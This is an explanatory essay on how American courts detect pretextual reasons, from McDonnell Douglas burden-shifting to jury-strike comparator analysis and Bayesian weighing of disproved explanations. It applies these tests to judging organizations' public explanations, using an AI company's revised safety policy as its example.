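# Legal Tests of Pretext as a Model for Judging Organizational Explanations

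## What a pretext is and why courts look for one

A pretext is a stated reason for a decision that conceals the decision-makers' actual reason. In a 2021 comment comparing several fields of law, Hudson traces the idea in American law to *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), where Chief Justice John Marshall warned that Congress might claim to be exercising its own powers while legislating on matters outside them. Since the 1970s, courts have developed detailed tests for pretext, mainly in employment discrimination cases, because employers who dismiss someone for their race or sex seldom admit it. In 2019 the U.S. Supreme Court extended the inquiry to government agencies in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, rejecting the reason a cabinet secretary had given for adding a citizenship question to the census.

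The same doubt arises outside court when an organization drops or weakens a public commitment (a reversal) and gives a reason that others do not believe. A recent example is Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. In 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe the old policy as a set of capability levels, each with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and a commitment to pause. In February 2026 the company replaced the commitment to pause with public goals and regular risk reports. Anthropic (2026) explained that its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that a single company might find the strictest safeguards impossible to achieve alone. An executive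 also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

Some critics think the real reason was money. Tech Trenches' newsletter essay *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the pledge's history with the company's valuation. The pledge existed when the company was valued at $4 billion and disappeared when it was valued at $380 billion, a few months before the company filed draft papers for a stock market listing. That sequence fits the company's own account about as well as it fits the critics' suspicion, since a firm can grow rich and find its rules unworkable over the same two and a half years. To avoid simply choosing the explanation they prefer, outsiders need to know what would count as evidence for either one, and judges have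 long practice with that problem.

### Three questions about a stated reason

Arguments over whether a reason was "the real one" tend to confuse three questions: whether the facts it cites are true, whether it would justify the decision if they were, and whether it motivated the decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) draws a similar distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, for which someone acts. Lawyers looking for a pretext want to find the motivating, or operative, reason, so a stated reason can be true and good and still be a pretext if it isn't what moved the people who decided.

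Suppose a hospital has promised its town a night clinic, then closes the clinic and explains that too few patients came. Attendance had halved, and a sensible board might well have closed the clinic for that reason. But this board had agreed months earlier to close it so that it could sell the building, and nobody looked at the attendance figures until the press office needed a public explanation. The low attendance played no part in the decision. Pretexts of this sort are the hardest to detect, because checking the facts turns up nothing wrong. A column on the legal site FindLaw gives a cruder example, in which a boss who dislikes tall people fires them for lateness, and they had in fact been late.

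Murray (2020), in *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, gives a more elaborate hypothetical example. The federal broadcasting regulator declares shirtless men on television indecent and defends the policy by predicting harm to children, a reason every court would accept as rational. It then emerges that the regulator mainly wanted to please the president by appealing to a bloc of religious voters.

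If attendance had instead been steady, and the board had closed the clinic because its members believed that people who fall ill at night can nearly always wait until morning, and had announced that reason, there would be no pretext. The reason would be bad, but the board would have sincerely believed it and acted on it. A weak reason is still some evidence of pretext. *Can Agencies Lie?* (Thorlin, 2021) quotes the definition in Black's Law Dictionary, which covers a "false or weak reason" put forward to hide the actual one, and an explanation too weak to have persuaded anybody makes people wonder what the actual reason was.

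In a third version, attendance had fallen and the board worried about it, but the board also wanted the money from the building. Its announcement mentions only attendance, which is a true reason and played a part in the decision. Organizations often give incomplete explanations like this, and the U.S. Supreme Court accepts much of this from government agencies. A court may not reject an agency's stated reasons merely because the agency might also have had unstated ones, and politics and public relations routinely influence such decisions. When one reason is acceptable and another is not, lawyers call this a mixed motive. An incomplete announcement comes closer to a pretext the less the stated reason influenced the decision, and no one has found a sharp line. As Thorlin reads the 2019 ruling, a stated reason becomes a pretext when its role in the decision was "insignificant", which leaves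 judges a lot of discretion.

Facts can also be accurate but misleading. Teaching slides from UT Law CLE (2022), a University of Texas programme for practising lawyers, include a manager who dismisses an employee for breaking the copy machine two years earlier. In another slide, he dismisses her for skipping work on a day when she and the rest of the office left early. Both reasons pass a simple fact-check. The delay exposes the pretext in the first example, and the fact that her colleagues kept their jobs exposes it in the second. Lawyers call such colleagues comparators.

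### What a pretext is not

An error is a false reason that the decision-makers believed. If a clerk miscounted the patients and the board closed the clinic because of the wrong number, the board was mistaken about the facts but truthful about its reason. Many American courts protect employers in that position under the honest-belief rule.

In Thorlin's account, a pretext is a lie about why someone acted. A hospital that claims to have three doctors on duty when it has one is lying about its staff, not about its reasons for a decision. An explanation can also include a lie and still give the true reason. A board that closed the clinic because of low attendance, for example, might exaggerate the drop to quiet its critics. A false statement in an explanation is therefore grounds for suspecting a pretext, but does not prove one.

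Hypocrisy is a gap between what people profess and what they do. A chairman who campaigns for night care, then votes to close the clinic and openly says the building is worth more empty, is a hypocrite, but he has not used a pretext. Complaints about corporate reversals are often about hypocrisy or broken promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, for instance, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing its change openly and in advance, but objects that it broke promises people had relied on. A reader can fully accept that objection and still believe every reason the company gave.

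Self-deception is harder to classify. Board members who wanted the money from the sale might persuade themselves that they decided because of attendance. Nobody lies, yet the stated reason did not influence the decision. Court definitions differ on whether this is pretext. One of those collected in Law Insider's *pretext, definition* treats a pretext as "a dishonest explanation", which would exclude the board's explanation. A 1986 ruling from West Virginia describes the search for pretext as a way of catching explanations that are "the product of hindsight", which would include the board's explanation even if it was honest. The broader term for what the 1986 court had in mind is post hoc rationalization, a reason supplied after the decision that played no part in making it. It is safer to reserve "pretext" for concealment, though in practice the evidence for pretext and post hoc rationalization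 is much the same, a reason that appears in the documents only after the decision.

Thorlin points out that the concept of pretext assumes that people can identify their own reasons, which some scientists dispute. He adds that organizations make this harder because they rarely have a single reason for anything. In one of his invented cases, a president wants to hurt a political rival who owns a coal company and orders the environmental regulator to write a rule that will do it. The regulator's chief devises a rule, her staff find that its benefits exceed its costs, and she issues it without mentioning the order. Most people would call the published explanation a pretext, although she may have found the analysis convincing, and nobody knows what she would have done if it had found that the costs exceeded the benefits.

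### The terms courts use

The person who brings a complaint is called the claimant, or usually the plaintiff in American courts. Before an employer has to answer for its motives at trial, the claimant must make a prima facie case, an initial showing strong enough to call for a reply. Merely alleging bad motives is not enough. In a hiring case, the claimant might show that she belongs to a legally protected group, that she was qualified for the job, and that the employer rejected her and kept looking for someone to fill it.

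"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. *Section 6 Persuasion and Production* (2011), a chapter on administrative law, explains that there must be enough evidence to give the fact-finder (the judge or jury that decides what happened) something to decide. The evidence need not convince anyone. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince, and whoever bears it loses if the fact-finder remains undecided. In discrimination cases, a prima facie case shifts the burden of production to the employer, while the burden of persuasion, as Hudson notes, stays with the claimant throughout.

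In civil cases, the fact-finder must usually be persuaded that the claimant's account is more likely than not to be true, a standard lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. A juror who thinks the account is 55 percent likely should find for the claimant, but exactly 50 percent is not enough. This standard is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt required for a criminal conviction. A finding of pretext in a civil case therefore means that concealment is the more likely explanation, and the finding may still be wrong.

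Many claims never reach a jury. On a motion for summary judgment, one side asks the judge to decide the case without a trial, arguing that no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. Much of the case law on pretext comes from this stage, where a claimant who "wins" has often shown only that a jury could find a pretext.

The evidence comes largely from discovery, the compulsory disclosure of documents and testimony before trial. Discovery gives a claimant access to the employer's emails and lets her lawyer question managers under oath. Most importantly, it can produce a contemporaneous record, meaning documents people created while making the decision, before they had to defend it.

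In cases against government agencies, by contrast, the court normally considers only the explanation the agency gave at the time and the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided. According to the Supreme Court, a challenger who wants to inquire into officials' thinking, or to obtain discovery beyond that record, must first make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior". Members of the public who doubt a company's explanation have less access to evidence than either kind of litigant, because they cannot compel disclosure and the company keeps its own records.

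### Why courts look behind the stated reason

For many purposes, courts do not look for a pretext. Thorlin observes that nobody asks whether a driver keeps to the speed limit out of public spirit or fear of a fine. Courts treat the police similarly. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), summarized in McKee's *Pretext Searches*, the Supreme Court held that an officer with a valid traffic ground for stopping a car may do so even if his real aim is to investigate a more serious crime.

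Courts look behind a stated reason when the law forbids a particular motive. An American employer may generally refuse to hire someone for a foolish reason or for none, but not because of the applicant's race. The same refusal can therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on the employer's motive, and an employer with an unlawful motive can easily hide it behind a neutral explanation. Jury selection raises the same difficulty. Lawyers may strike a certain number of potential jurors without giving a reason, which makes it easy to strike people for their race. Once a defendant has made a prima facie case of discrimination, the prosecutor must offer a neutral explanation for the judge to test.

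Courts have a different reason to look for pretext when a body owes the public a true account. In its 2019 opinion, the Supreme Court treated the duty to explain as a way to get agencies to give "genuine justifications for important decisions," so that courts and interested citizens can examine them. Hudson calls this use of pretext a method of political accountability, as distinct from the search for illegal discrimination.

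Scholars disagree about whether that is sufficient grounds. Murray thinks courts should act against forbidden considerations and treat a cover story only as evidence of them. On this view, the broadcasting rule about shirtless men would stand. Thorlin concedes that a court deprives the country of a good rule when it strikes down a well-justified one because of its makers' motives. But Thorlin still thinks the grounds are sufficient, because Congress gives agencies power because of their expertise, and an agency that lies about why it acted undercuts the basis for that power.

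The disagreement matters for companies because no general rule forbids them to drop a voluntary commitment for profit, so proving that a company did so does not prove that it acted unlawfully. The critic's complaint has to rest on the idea that a company owes the public a true explanation when it withdraws a promise it asked the public to rely on. Statute and precedent impose that duty on agencies, but a critic has to argue that it also applies to a company's voluntary promise.

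## Burden-shifting and what a disproved reason shows

American courts usually test for an employer's pretext with a three-step procedure from the U.S. Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Lawyers call it burden-shifting because the duty to produce evidence passes from the claimant to the employer and back. In the last step, the claimant tries to disprove the employer's stated reason, and judges have argued for decades about what follows if the claimant succeeds.

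### Green's case, step by step

Green, a Black mechanic and laboratory technician, worked for the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in St. Louis from 1956 until August 1964, when the company laid him off in a general workforce reduction. He was a civil rights activist, and he protested that his dismissal and the company's hiring practices were racially motivated. In one protest, a "stall-in", teams of drivers planned to block the five main roads to the plant during the morning rush hour. Green stopped his car on one of them and refused to move it. The police towed the car and arrested him, and he pleaded guilty to obstructing traffic. In July 1965, during another demonstration, someone padlocked the front door of an office building, trapping some of the company's employees inside. Green knew of the plan, but how far he took part is uncertain. About three weeks later the company advertised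 for mechanics. Green applied, and the company turned him down because of the two protests.

He sued under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The appeals court judges disagreed about who had to prove what, so the Supreme Court set the order in which each side must present its proof.

Green first had to make a prima facie case by showing that he belonged to a racial minority, that he had applied and was qualified for a job the company was trying to fill, that the company had rejected him, and that it had then kept looking for people with his qualifications. He did this easily, since the company was still seeking mechanics and conceded that his past work had been "satisfactory". Together, these facts rule out the two most common explanations for a rejection, that there was no vacancy or that the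 applicant could not do the work, though none of them is direct evidence of racism.

The company then had to give a legitimate, nondiscriminatory reason, and it cited the protests. The appeals court had said this reason was "subjective" and deserved little weight. The justices thought it deserved much more weight because Title VII does not require an employer to rehire someone who has deliberately broken the law to disrupt its business.

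Green was then entitled to a fair chance to show that the reason was a pretext. He could not deny the stall-in, so the reason was true, and the Court had just said that it was a good one. He could still dispute whether the company had acted on it. The justices thought the most relevant evidence would be that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious to it. If it had, then Green's lawbreaking was not the reason it rejected him. The justices also mentioned the company's treatment of Green while he worked there, its reaction to his lawful activism, and its general record of employing minorities. They cautioned that statistics about a whole workforce, though helpful, might not settle why a company turned down one man. They sent the case back for a new trial and told the trial judge to let the rejection stand unless Green proved pretext.

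### What the employer has to do

The 1973 opinion left some doubt about how much an employer must do to answer a prima facie case. The Court settled the point in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). Burdine worked in a division of a Texas state agency that provided training and jobs for unskilled people. The federal Labor Department, which funded the division, thought it was inefficient and agreed to keep funding it only if the agency reorganized the staff. The agency's director dismissed Burdine and two others and kept a man as the division's only professional employee. He testified that the three people he dismissed did not work well together.

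An appeals court held that this testimony was not enough. It required the employer to prove both that its lawful reason existed and that the man it kept was better qualified than Burdine. The court feared that employers who only had to state a reason could "compose fictitious, but legitimate, reasons" for whatever they had done.

Justice Lewis Powell, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, rejected both requirements. A prima facie case creates a presumption of discrimination, so the claimant wins if the fact-finder believes her evidence and the employer offers no explanation. To remove the presumption, the employer must produce evidence of a lawful reason, but it "need not persuade the court that it was actually motivated" by that reason. Only the burden of production shifts to the employer. The claimant can meet her burden of persuasion by showing either that discrimination was the likelier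 motive or that the employer's explanation is "unworthy of credence".

Powell also answered the worry that employers might invent reasons. The employer's explanation must be clear, reasonably specific and introduced through evidence, not just a lawyer's argument. The employer will normally try to support its reason, because a fact-finder who disbelieves it may decide for the claimant. The claimant can also test the reason through discovery and the files of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that investigates such complaints.

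The procedure is useful mainly because it demands a specific reason, which the claimant can check and perhaps disprove. If an employer says that a worker it dismissed "wasn't the right fit", she can do almost nothing with that. If it says that she missed three deadlines in March, she can find out whether the deadlines existed, who set them, whether colleagues who missed theirs kept their jobs, and whether anyone complained about deadlines in March. An employer with something to hide would prefer to say nothing or to say something vague, and the procedure penalizes both. It also spares the claimant from guessing at every motive the employer might have had. Powell described the purpose as progressively sharpening "the inquiry into the elusive factual question of intentional discrimination".

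An employer can pass most of these checks by citing a true and specific reason that it did not act on. The hospital board that closed its night clinic to sell the building could produce accurate attendance figures, just as McDonnell Douglas could produce Green's guilty plea. The claimant then has to show that the reason was not the basis for the decision, which is why the justices asked how the company had treated white workers.

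### When the stated reason fails

The Supreme Court divided five to four on whether a claimant has won her case once the fact-finder concludes that the employer did not act for the reason it gave.

Melvin Hicks, a Black man, was a shift commander at St. Mary's, a halfway house run by Missouri's corrections department. His record was satisfactory until January 1984, when he got a new superintendent and a new immediate supervisor. Over the next few months his superiors suspended, reprimanded, demoted and finally fired him. They cited the severity and the number of his rule violations, but the trial judge believed neither reason. Hicks was the only supervisor they punished for what his subordinates did, and they had overlooked or treated lightly similar and worse violations by his co-workers. His supervisor had also manufactured the final quarrel to provoke Hicks into threatening him.

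The judge nevertheless ruled against Hicks. He found that Hicks had proved "a crusade to terminate him" but not that it was "racially, rather than personally, motivated". Two Black members sat on the board that recommended disciplining Hicks. His Black subordinates, who had committed the actual violations, went unpunished, and the number of Black employees at St. Mary's had stayed constant. An appeals court reversed the decision, holding that Hicks was entitled to win once he had discredited every reason his employer gave.

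Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993) rejected that rule. A fact-finder who disbelieves the employer's reasons may infer discrimination from that disbelief and the prima facie case, but does not have to. Once the employer has produced a reason, true or false, the presumption "simply drops out of the picture", and the claimant still has to persuade the fact-finder that the employer acted because of race. Scalia argued that Title VII makes employers liable for discriminating, and that giving an unbelievable explanation is a different and much less serious matter.

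Scalia illustrated this with an invented company. A minority group makes up 10 percent of the local labour market but 40 percent of the company's workforce. A hiring officer from that group rejects an applicant from the same group. The company later fires the officer, so its explanation for the rejection has to come from a witness with a grudge against it. If the jury finds the explanation incorrect, the appeals court's rule requires it to award damages, even if no juror thinks the company discriminated. Scalia also objected to calling every disbelieved employer a liar, because a company depends on what an employee, often a junior one, says about his own state of mind. If a fact-finder thinks that testimony is slightly more likely wrong than right, that does not show that anyone lied.

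Justice David Souter and three colleagues dissented, arguing that Scalia had discarded the chief benefit of the procedure. As Souter understood the earlier cases, the employer "chooses the battleground" when it gives its reason, and the claimant wins by proving that reason false. Under the majority's rule, a judge can reject the employer's reason and then decide for the employer on a reason it never gave. Hicks lost at trial this way, since a personal grudge was not one of the two reasons St. Mary's had offered. Souter expected longer trials and more discovery, because a careful claimant would now have to prepare against every innocent motive that might be "lurking in the record".

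He also noticed a perverse incentive. An employer that admits it cannot say why it dismissed someone will lose if the employee has proved a prima facie case. If it invents a reason instead, it gets past the presumption and may win even though nobody believes it. Scalia answered that many procedural rules work this way. A defendant who ignores a lawsuit loses by default, while one who files false denials gets a hearing, and the law has separate penalties for perjury.

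The two justices were largely answering different questions. Scalia asked what a false reason proves, and he has the stronger argument on that question, because people who act from spite, favouritism or embarrassment also make up reasons. Souter asked what would induce employers to give their actual reasons. An employer that is held to its explanation takes a risk by giving a false one. The majority's rule reduces that risk, which is a real drawback even if Scalia is right about the logic.

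After *Hicks*, some appeals courts went further than Scalia's opinion required. They held that a claimant who had disproved the employer's reason must always bring separate evidence of discrimination, an approach known as "pretext-plus". The U.S. Supreme Court rejected it in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000).

Roger Reeves was 57 and had spent 40 years with a manufacturer of toilet seats, where he supervised a production line and recorded his workers' hours. The company fired him in 1995, saying that he had kept inaccurate attendance records. At trial he rebutted this explanation. Most of the alleged errors were entries showing workers arriving at exactly 7 a.m., when their shift began. Reeves and a fellow supervisor testified that the time clock often failed to read workers' cards, so they checked who was at the workstations and wrote in "7 a.m." themselves. The director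 of manufacturing, who had ordered the audit of the timesheets, admitted that the clock sometimes malfunctioned. According to Reeves, the director told him on the day of his dismissal that he was being fired for failing to report a worker absent on two days in September. Reeves had been in hospital on both days. The company had never calculated what his alleged errors cost it. Reeves also testified that the director had told him he was so old that he "must have come over on the Mayflower".

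The jury found for Reeves, but the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the verdict. It accepted that a jury might reasonably have disbelieved the company, but thought Reeves had too little evidence that his age was the reason. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that a prima facie case, combined with enough evidence to reject the employer's explanation, can be enough to support a verdict of discrimination. The Court relied partly on a general principle of evidence law that a fact-finder may treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. It also reasoned that an employer is in the best position to know why it acted, so if its own account fails, discrimination "may well be the most likely alternative explanation".

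The U.S. Supreme Court said that this will not always be so. An employer should win as a matter of law if the record conclusively reveals another, nondiscriminatory reason for its decision. It should also win if the claimant has raised only a weak doubt about the stated reason and there is abundant, undisputed evidence that no discrimination took place. The justices cited an earlier appeals court opinion that an employer may lie "to conceal something other than discrimination", in which case the inference of discrimination is weak or nonexistent. For example, a manager who dismisses a worker to make room for his nephew, and then blames her performance, is hiding his motive, but the motive is not her race. The Court said that the weight of the inference in a given case depends on the strength of the prima facie case, the strength of the proof that the explanation is false, and any other evidence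 that supports the employer.

### How much a false reason proves

Bayes' theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes it clear why the same discovery can be decisive in one case and feeble in another. In its simplest form the rule uses odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the suspicion is correct, divided by its probability if the suspicion is wrong. Judges do not calculate this way, and the numbers that follow are invented.

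Suppose an observer thinks, before examining the stated reason, that there is a 20 percent chance of a particular hidden motive, or odds of 1 to 4. The stated reason then turns out to be false, and false reasons are six times as likely when the hidden motive exists as when it does not. The new odds are 6 to 4, or a probability of 60 percent, which would be enough in a civil case.

Counting cases gives the same result. Among 100 such decisions, 20 have the hidden motive and 80 do not. If organizations give a false reason in 60 percent of the decisions with the motive and 10 percent of those without it, they will give 12 false reasons that conceal the motive and 8 that do not. The motive is therefore present in 12 of the 20 decisions with a false reason, or 60 percent.

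Now suppose that organizations often give false reasons for innocent decisions too. They may want to spare someone's feelings or avoid admitting a blunder, or the person who wrote the explanation may not have known why the decision was made and guessed. Some false reasons are honest mistakes, which many courts excuse under the honest-belief rule. If false reasons appear in 30 percent of the innocent decisions instead of 10 percent, the likelihood ratio falls from six to two. Twelve false reasons still conceal the motive, but 24 now do not, so the probability is 12 out of 36, or 33 percent. The observer has good grounds for being more suspicious than before, but the suspicion is still twice as likely to be wrong as right.

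The starting probability matters as much as the likelihood ratio. If it is 20 percent, the ratio must exceed four to bring the probability over one half. If it is 40 percent, the ratio only has to exceed one and a half, so even the weak ratio of two gives 57 percent. These two quantities correspond fairly closely to the factors in *Reeves*. A strong prima facie case raises the starting probability, and an explanation that only a guilty employer would be likely to invent raises the ratio.

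The invented violations in *Hicks* could not show whether the supervisors acted from personal dislike or racism, because supervisors who want to get rid of a man they dislike will invent violations just as readily as supervisors who want to get rid of him because he is Black. The invention was good evidence only against the claim that they were simply enforcing the rules. Hicks also needed evidence that fit one of those two motives better than the other. Reeves had such evidence about age bias in the remark about the Mayflower. If a manager who is biased about age is three times as likely to make such a remark as one who isn't, the remark raises a 33 percent probability of bias to 60 percent. Likelihood ratios like this one can be multiplied together only when the pieces of evidence are independent, so two false statements drafted by the same press officer on the same afternoon are only slightly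 stronger evidence than one.

The calculation also assumes that the observer is certain the reason is false, and fact-finders rarely are. In the first set of 100 decisions, 80 came with a true reason, and 8 of those (10 percent) had the hidden motive anyway. If an observer is only 70 percent sure that the stated reason is false, the chance of a hidden motive is 70 percent of 60 (the figure for false reasons) plus 30 percent of 10, or 45 percent. So someone can think that a reason is probably false, and that a false reason would probably mean a hidden motive, and still be wrong to conclude that there probably was one. This lends some support to Scalia's reluctance to treat disbelief as proof of lying.

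The same reasoning applies to an organization's public explanation. If the hospital's attendance figures turn out to be false, the board may have been hiding the sale of the building, a quarrel with the clinic's doctors, or a mistake in its budget. Refuting the figures makes all three more likely, so a critic needs further evidence to show that it was the sale.

### The dispute over keeping the procedure

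The Court designed its three steps for a judge who has heard all the evidence and has to decide what happened. Title VII did not provide for jury trials until 1991. Courts now use the steps mostly at summary judgment, before anyone has to decide what happened, and much of the current criticism is about that change.

Justice Clarence Thomas (2025) criticized the procedure at length in *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, when the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to it. Ronald Hittle, a devout Christian, was fire chief of the Californian city. His supervisor told him to attend a leadership course, then rebuked him for choosing a religious one. The city hired an investigator, who questioned him at length about his faith. Two of the four "most serious" acts of misconduct in the investigator's report concerned attendance at the religious event on city time, and the city removed Hittle for the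 reasons in the report. The lower courts dismissed his claim because he had not shown that those reasons were a pretext. Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought Hittle had more than likely produced enough evidence for a jury. The case shows how a search for concealment can mislead. Some of Hittle's evidence was in the city's own stated reasons, and a court that looks only for a hidden motive may give too little attention to the content of those reasons.

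Thomas objected that the Court made the procedure up in 1973 without any basis in Title VII. A claimant facing summary judgment does not have to prove anything yet, but the procedure's vocabulary of "establishing" a case and showing pretext "by a preponderance" leads some judges to demand proof. Other judges treat the steps as the only way to win, and so may overlook evidence that fits none of them. Courts also disagree about whether a claimant must make a prima facie case at summary judgment. Thomas listed a dozen opinions in which judges had complained about the procedure, including one in which Brett Kavanaugh, before he joined the Supreme Court, called the prima facie step "a largely unnecessary sideshow".

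Thomas returned to the subject three months later in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Ames, a heterosexual woman, said that her employer had passed her over for a lesbian colleague and then given her own job to a gay man. Several appeals courts required plaintiffs from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The Congressional Research Service's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court unanimously struck down this requirement and declined to consider a wider challenge to the 1973 procedure. Thomas, again with Gorsuch, wrote separately that the procedure works badly when motives are mixed, and that "litigants and lower courts are free to proceed without" it. Title VII now allows a claimant to win by showing that race was one motive among others,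 so requiring her to disprove the employer's reason altogether may be too demanding.

The main alternative is to drop the steps and ask whether the evidence as a whole would allow a reasonable jury to find discrimination. In the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, judges call evidence that meets this standard a "convincing mosaic". Proof that an explanation was false can be part of that evidence, but a claimant may also succeed without it. Judge Kevin Newsom of that court argued in 2023 that the older procedure "obfuscates the critical inquiry". The court considered again how the two methods relate in *Ismael v. Roundtree* in December 2025.

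The Supreme Court has so far declined to reconsider the procedure. In January 2026 it refused to hear *Licinio*, another case about it. In September, two more petitions to end the procedure were due before the justices, according to Law360's *Justices Get Chance To Tackle Growing Criticism Of Bias Test*. In October the Court turned away a Black career counselor who had asked it to reconsider the procedure, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

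Lower courts therefore still use the steps, some unwillingly. In *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company*, which the Fifth Circuit decided in August 2026, an employee asked the judges to follow Thomas and abandon the procedure. They answered that earlier decisions of their own court bound them, "however convincing" the call might be. Two of the three judges added a separate opinion saying that the procedure is wrong and that they would welcome a suitable case for revisiting it.

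In *Holloway*, the company had fired Brandon Holloway for breaking its purchasing rules and for putting about $215 of petrol and dinner on a corporate credit card, and he admitted the credit card violation. His evidence that colleagues of another race got better treatment was, in his own words, "based off of how I feel and off of how other people feel", which was too little to form a mosaic. The choice of method matters much less for claimants with almost no evidence than for those like Hittle, who had a fair amount that did not fit the steps.

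Souter's dissent in *Hicks* contains the best arguments for keeping the procedure. Victims of discrimination rarely have direct evidence of anyone's motives, and it would be "utterly impractical" to make them eliminate every innocent reason an employer might have had. The presumption addresses this by requiring the employer to give its reason. If a judge asked only whether a jury could find discrimination, a qualified applicant who knew only that the employer had rejected her and kept looking might lose before the employer had explained itself. Defenders can add that many of Thomas's examples are of judges misusing the steps. The Supreme Court said in *Ames* that it never meant the requirements of a prima facie case to be "rigid, mechanized, or ritualistic", and courts could follow that advice while keeping the rest of the procedure.

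The critics' case is stronger once the employer has given its reason. From then on the steps add little, and a judge who works through them one at a time may miss what the evidence shows as a whole. In his 2008 opinion, Kavanaugh wrote that when an employer has already stated its reason, the judge should not stop to decide whether the claimant made out a prima facie case. This approach keeps what is useful in the steps, since the employer still has a definite explanation to defend, and lets the judge go straight to whether a jury could find that discrimination was behind the decision.

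## The signs courts accept as evidence of pretext

Organizations seldom write down a hidden motive, so most evidence of one is circumstantial. The U.S. Supreme Court listed the main kinds in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone 15 acres for 190 subsidized townhouses, which the developer would have had to market in a way designed to make them racially integrated. In the 1970 census, 27 of the suburb's 64,000 residents were Black.

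The justices held that the challengers had to prove that race was one of the motives for the refusal. A judge could consider how much more heavily the decision fell on one race than another, the history behind it, the events leading up to it, and any departure from the usual procedure. A judge could also consider whether the village had gone against the factors it normally thought important, and whether officials had made revealing statements at the time. The justices did not mean the list to be complete. Employment and jury cases have added other signs, chiefly changing explanations, different treatment of people in similar situations, and records created after a decision to justify it.

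The village won because most of the signs were missing. The refusal arguably fell more heavily on minorities, who made up 18 percent of the area's population and 40 percent of the income groups eligible for the housing. But the village had zoned the land for single-family homes since 1959. Its policy of allowing apartments mainly as a buffer between houses and businesses was older than the project, and the village had refused other proposals on the same ground. The planning commission had held two extra hearings, partly to help the developer make its case, and the minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. An outsider who uses the list fairly has to count the missing signs too, as the justices did.

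### Comparators and the jury cases

If an organization gives a reason for an action but doesn't act the same way whenever that reason applies, the reason cannot be the whole explanation. Courts have applied this test in most detail to peremptory strikes, which let lawyers remove potential jurors without giving a reason.

In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court gave judges a three-step test, much like the one for employers, for deciding whether a prosecutor struck a potential juror because of race. The defendant first makes a prima facie case, often by counting the strikes. The prosecutor then gives a race-neutral reason for each strike, and the judge decides whether those were the actual reasons. Some states have since replaced the procedure, but it still applies elsewhere.

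A hurried judge can easily skip the last step. In *Pitchford v. Cain* (2026), a Mississippi prosecutor struck four of the five Black potential jurors. He explained that one had come back late to court, two had brothers with convictions for violent crimes, and the fourth was a young, unmarried father like the defendant. The trial judge called each reason race-neutral and moved on without deciding whether it was the real one. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that the state courts had unreasonably held that the defence had given up its chance to contest the reasons. The dissenters accepted the three steps but thought the state courts could reasonably find that the defence had raised its comparison with white jurors too late.

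The Supreme Court explained why such comparisons matter in *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005). Of 20 Black people on a panel of 108, only one served on the jury. Nine left for cause or by agreement, and Texas prosecutors struck the other ten, or 91 percent of those still eligible. The Court called these numbers remarkable, but found side-by-side comparisons of struck and accepted jurors "more powerful". Lawyers never strike at random, so the people removed might have had something other than race in common, such as doubts about the death penalty. A comparison can test that explanation by checking whether the prosecutor kept white jurors with the same doubts. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Overturns Texas Death Penalty Conviction Because of Racial Bias* lists other evidence in the case, including different questions for Black and white jurors and a culture of bias in the prosecutor's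 office.

*Foster v. Chatman* (2016) contains a series of failed comparisons. When Georgia tried Timothy Foster for murder in 1987, 42 potential jurors qualified, five of them Black. The judge excused one of the five. The prosecutor, Stephen Lanier, used nine of his ten strikes, including four to remove the remaining Black jurors. Nine names drawn at random from the 42 would include all four about once in 900 draws.

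Lanier gave 11 reasons for striking one of them, Marilyn Garrett. One was that she was divorced, but he accepted three of the four divorced white jurors. Another was that she was too young at 34, but he accepted eight white jurors under 36, including one who was 21 and served on the jury. He also said he distrusted her because she denied knowing the victim's neighbourhood, although she had gone to school there. Yet he accepted a white woman who gave practically the same answer and lived less than half a mile from the murder scene.

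Parties accused of pretext usually reply that the two cases were different. Lanier said he had struck Eddie Hood, another Black juror, because Hood had a son about the defendant's age. He had accepted a white man with a 17-year-old son, but the state pointed out that Hood's son had been convicted of theft, which Lanier had called "basically the same thing" as the charge against Foster. Hood's son had stolen hubcaps from a car, while Foster was accused of killing a 79-year-old woman in her home. No two people match in every respect, so a difference can support a stated reason only if it would matter to someone actually acting on that reason.

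In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the same prosecutor had tried Curtis Flowers six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store. Leaving out the fifth trial, for which there are no figures, he struck 41 of the 42 Black potential jurors he could have removed. At the sixth trial he struck five of the six Black potential jurors. The prosecution asked those five people 145 questions, or 29 each, and asked the 11 seated white jurors a total of 12, or about one each.

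One of the five was Carolyn Wright. The prosecution said she knew several defence witnesses, had worked at the same Wal-Mart as Flowers's father, and had once been sued by the furniture store. The Supreme Court compared her with three white jurors who also knew many people in the case but whom the prosecution had not questioned individually about those connections.

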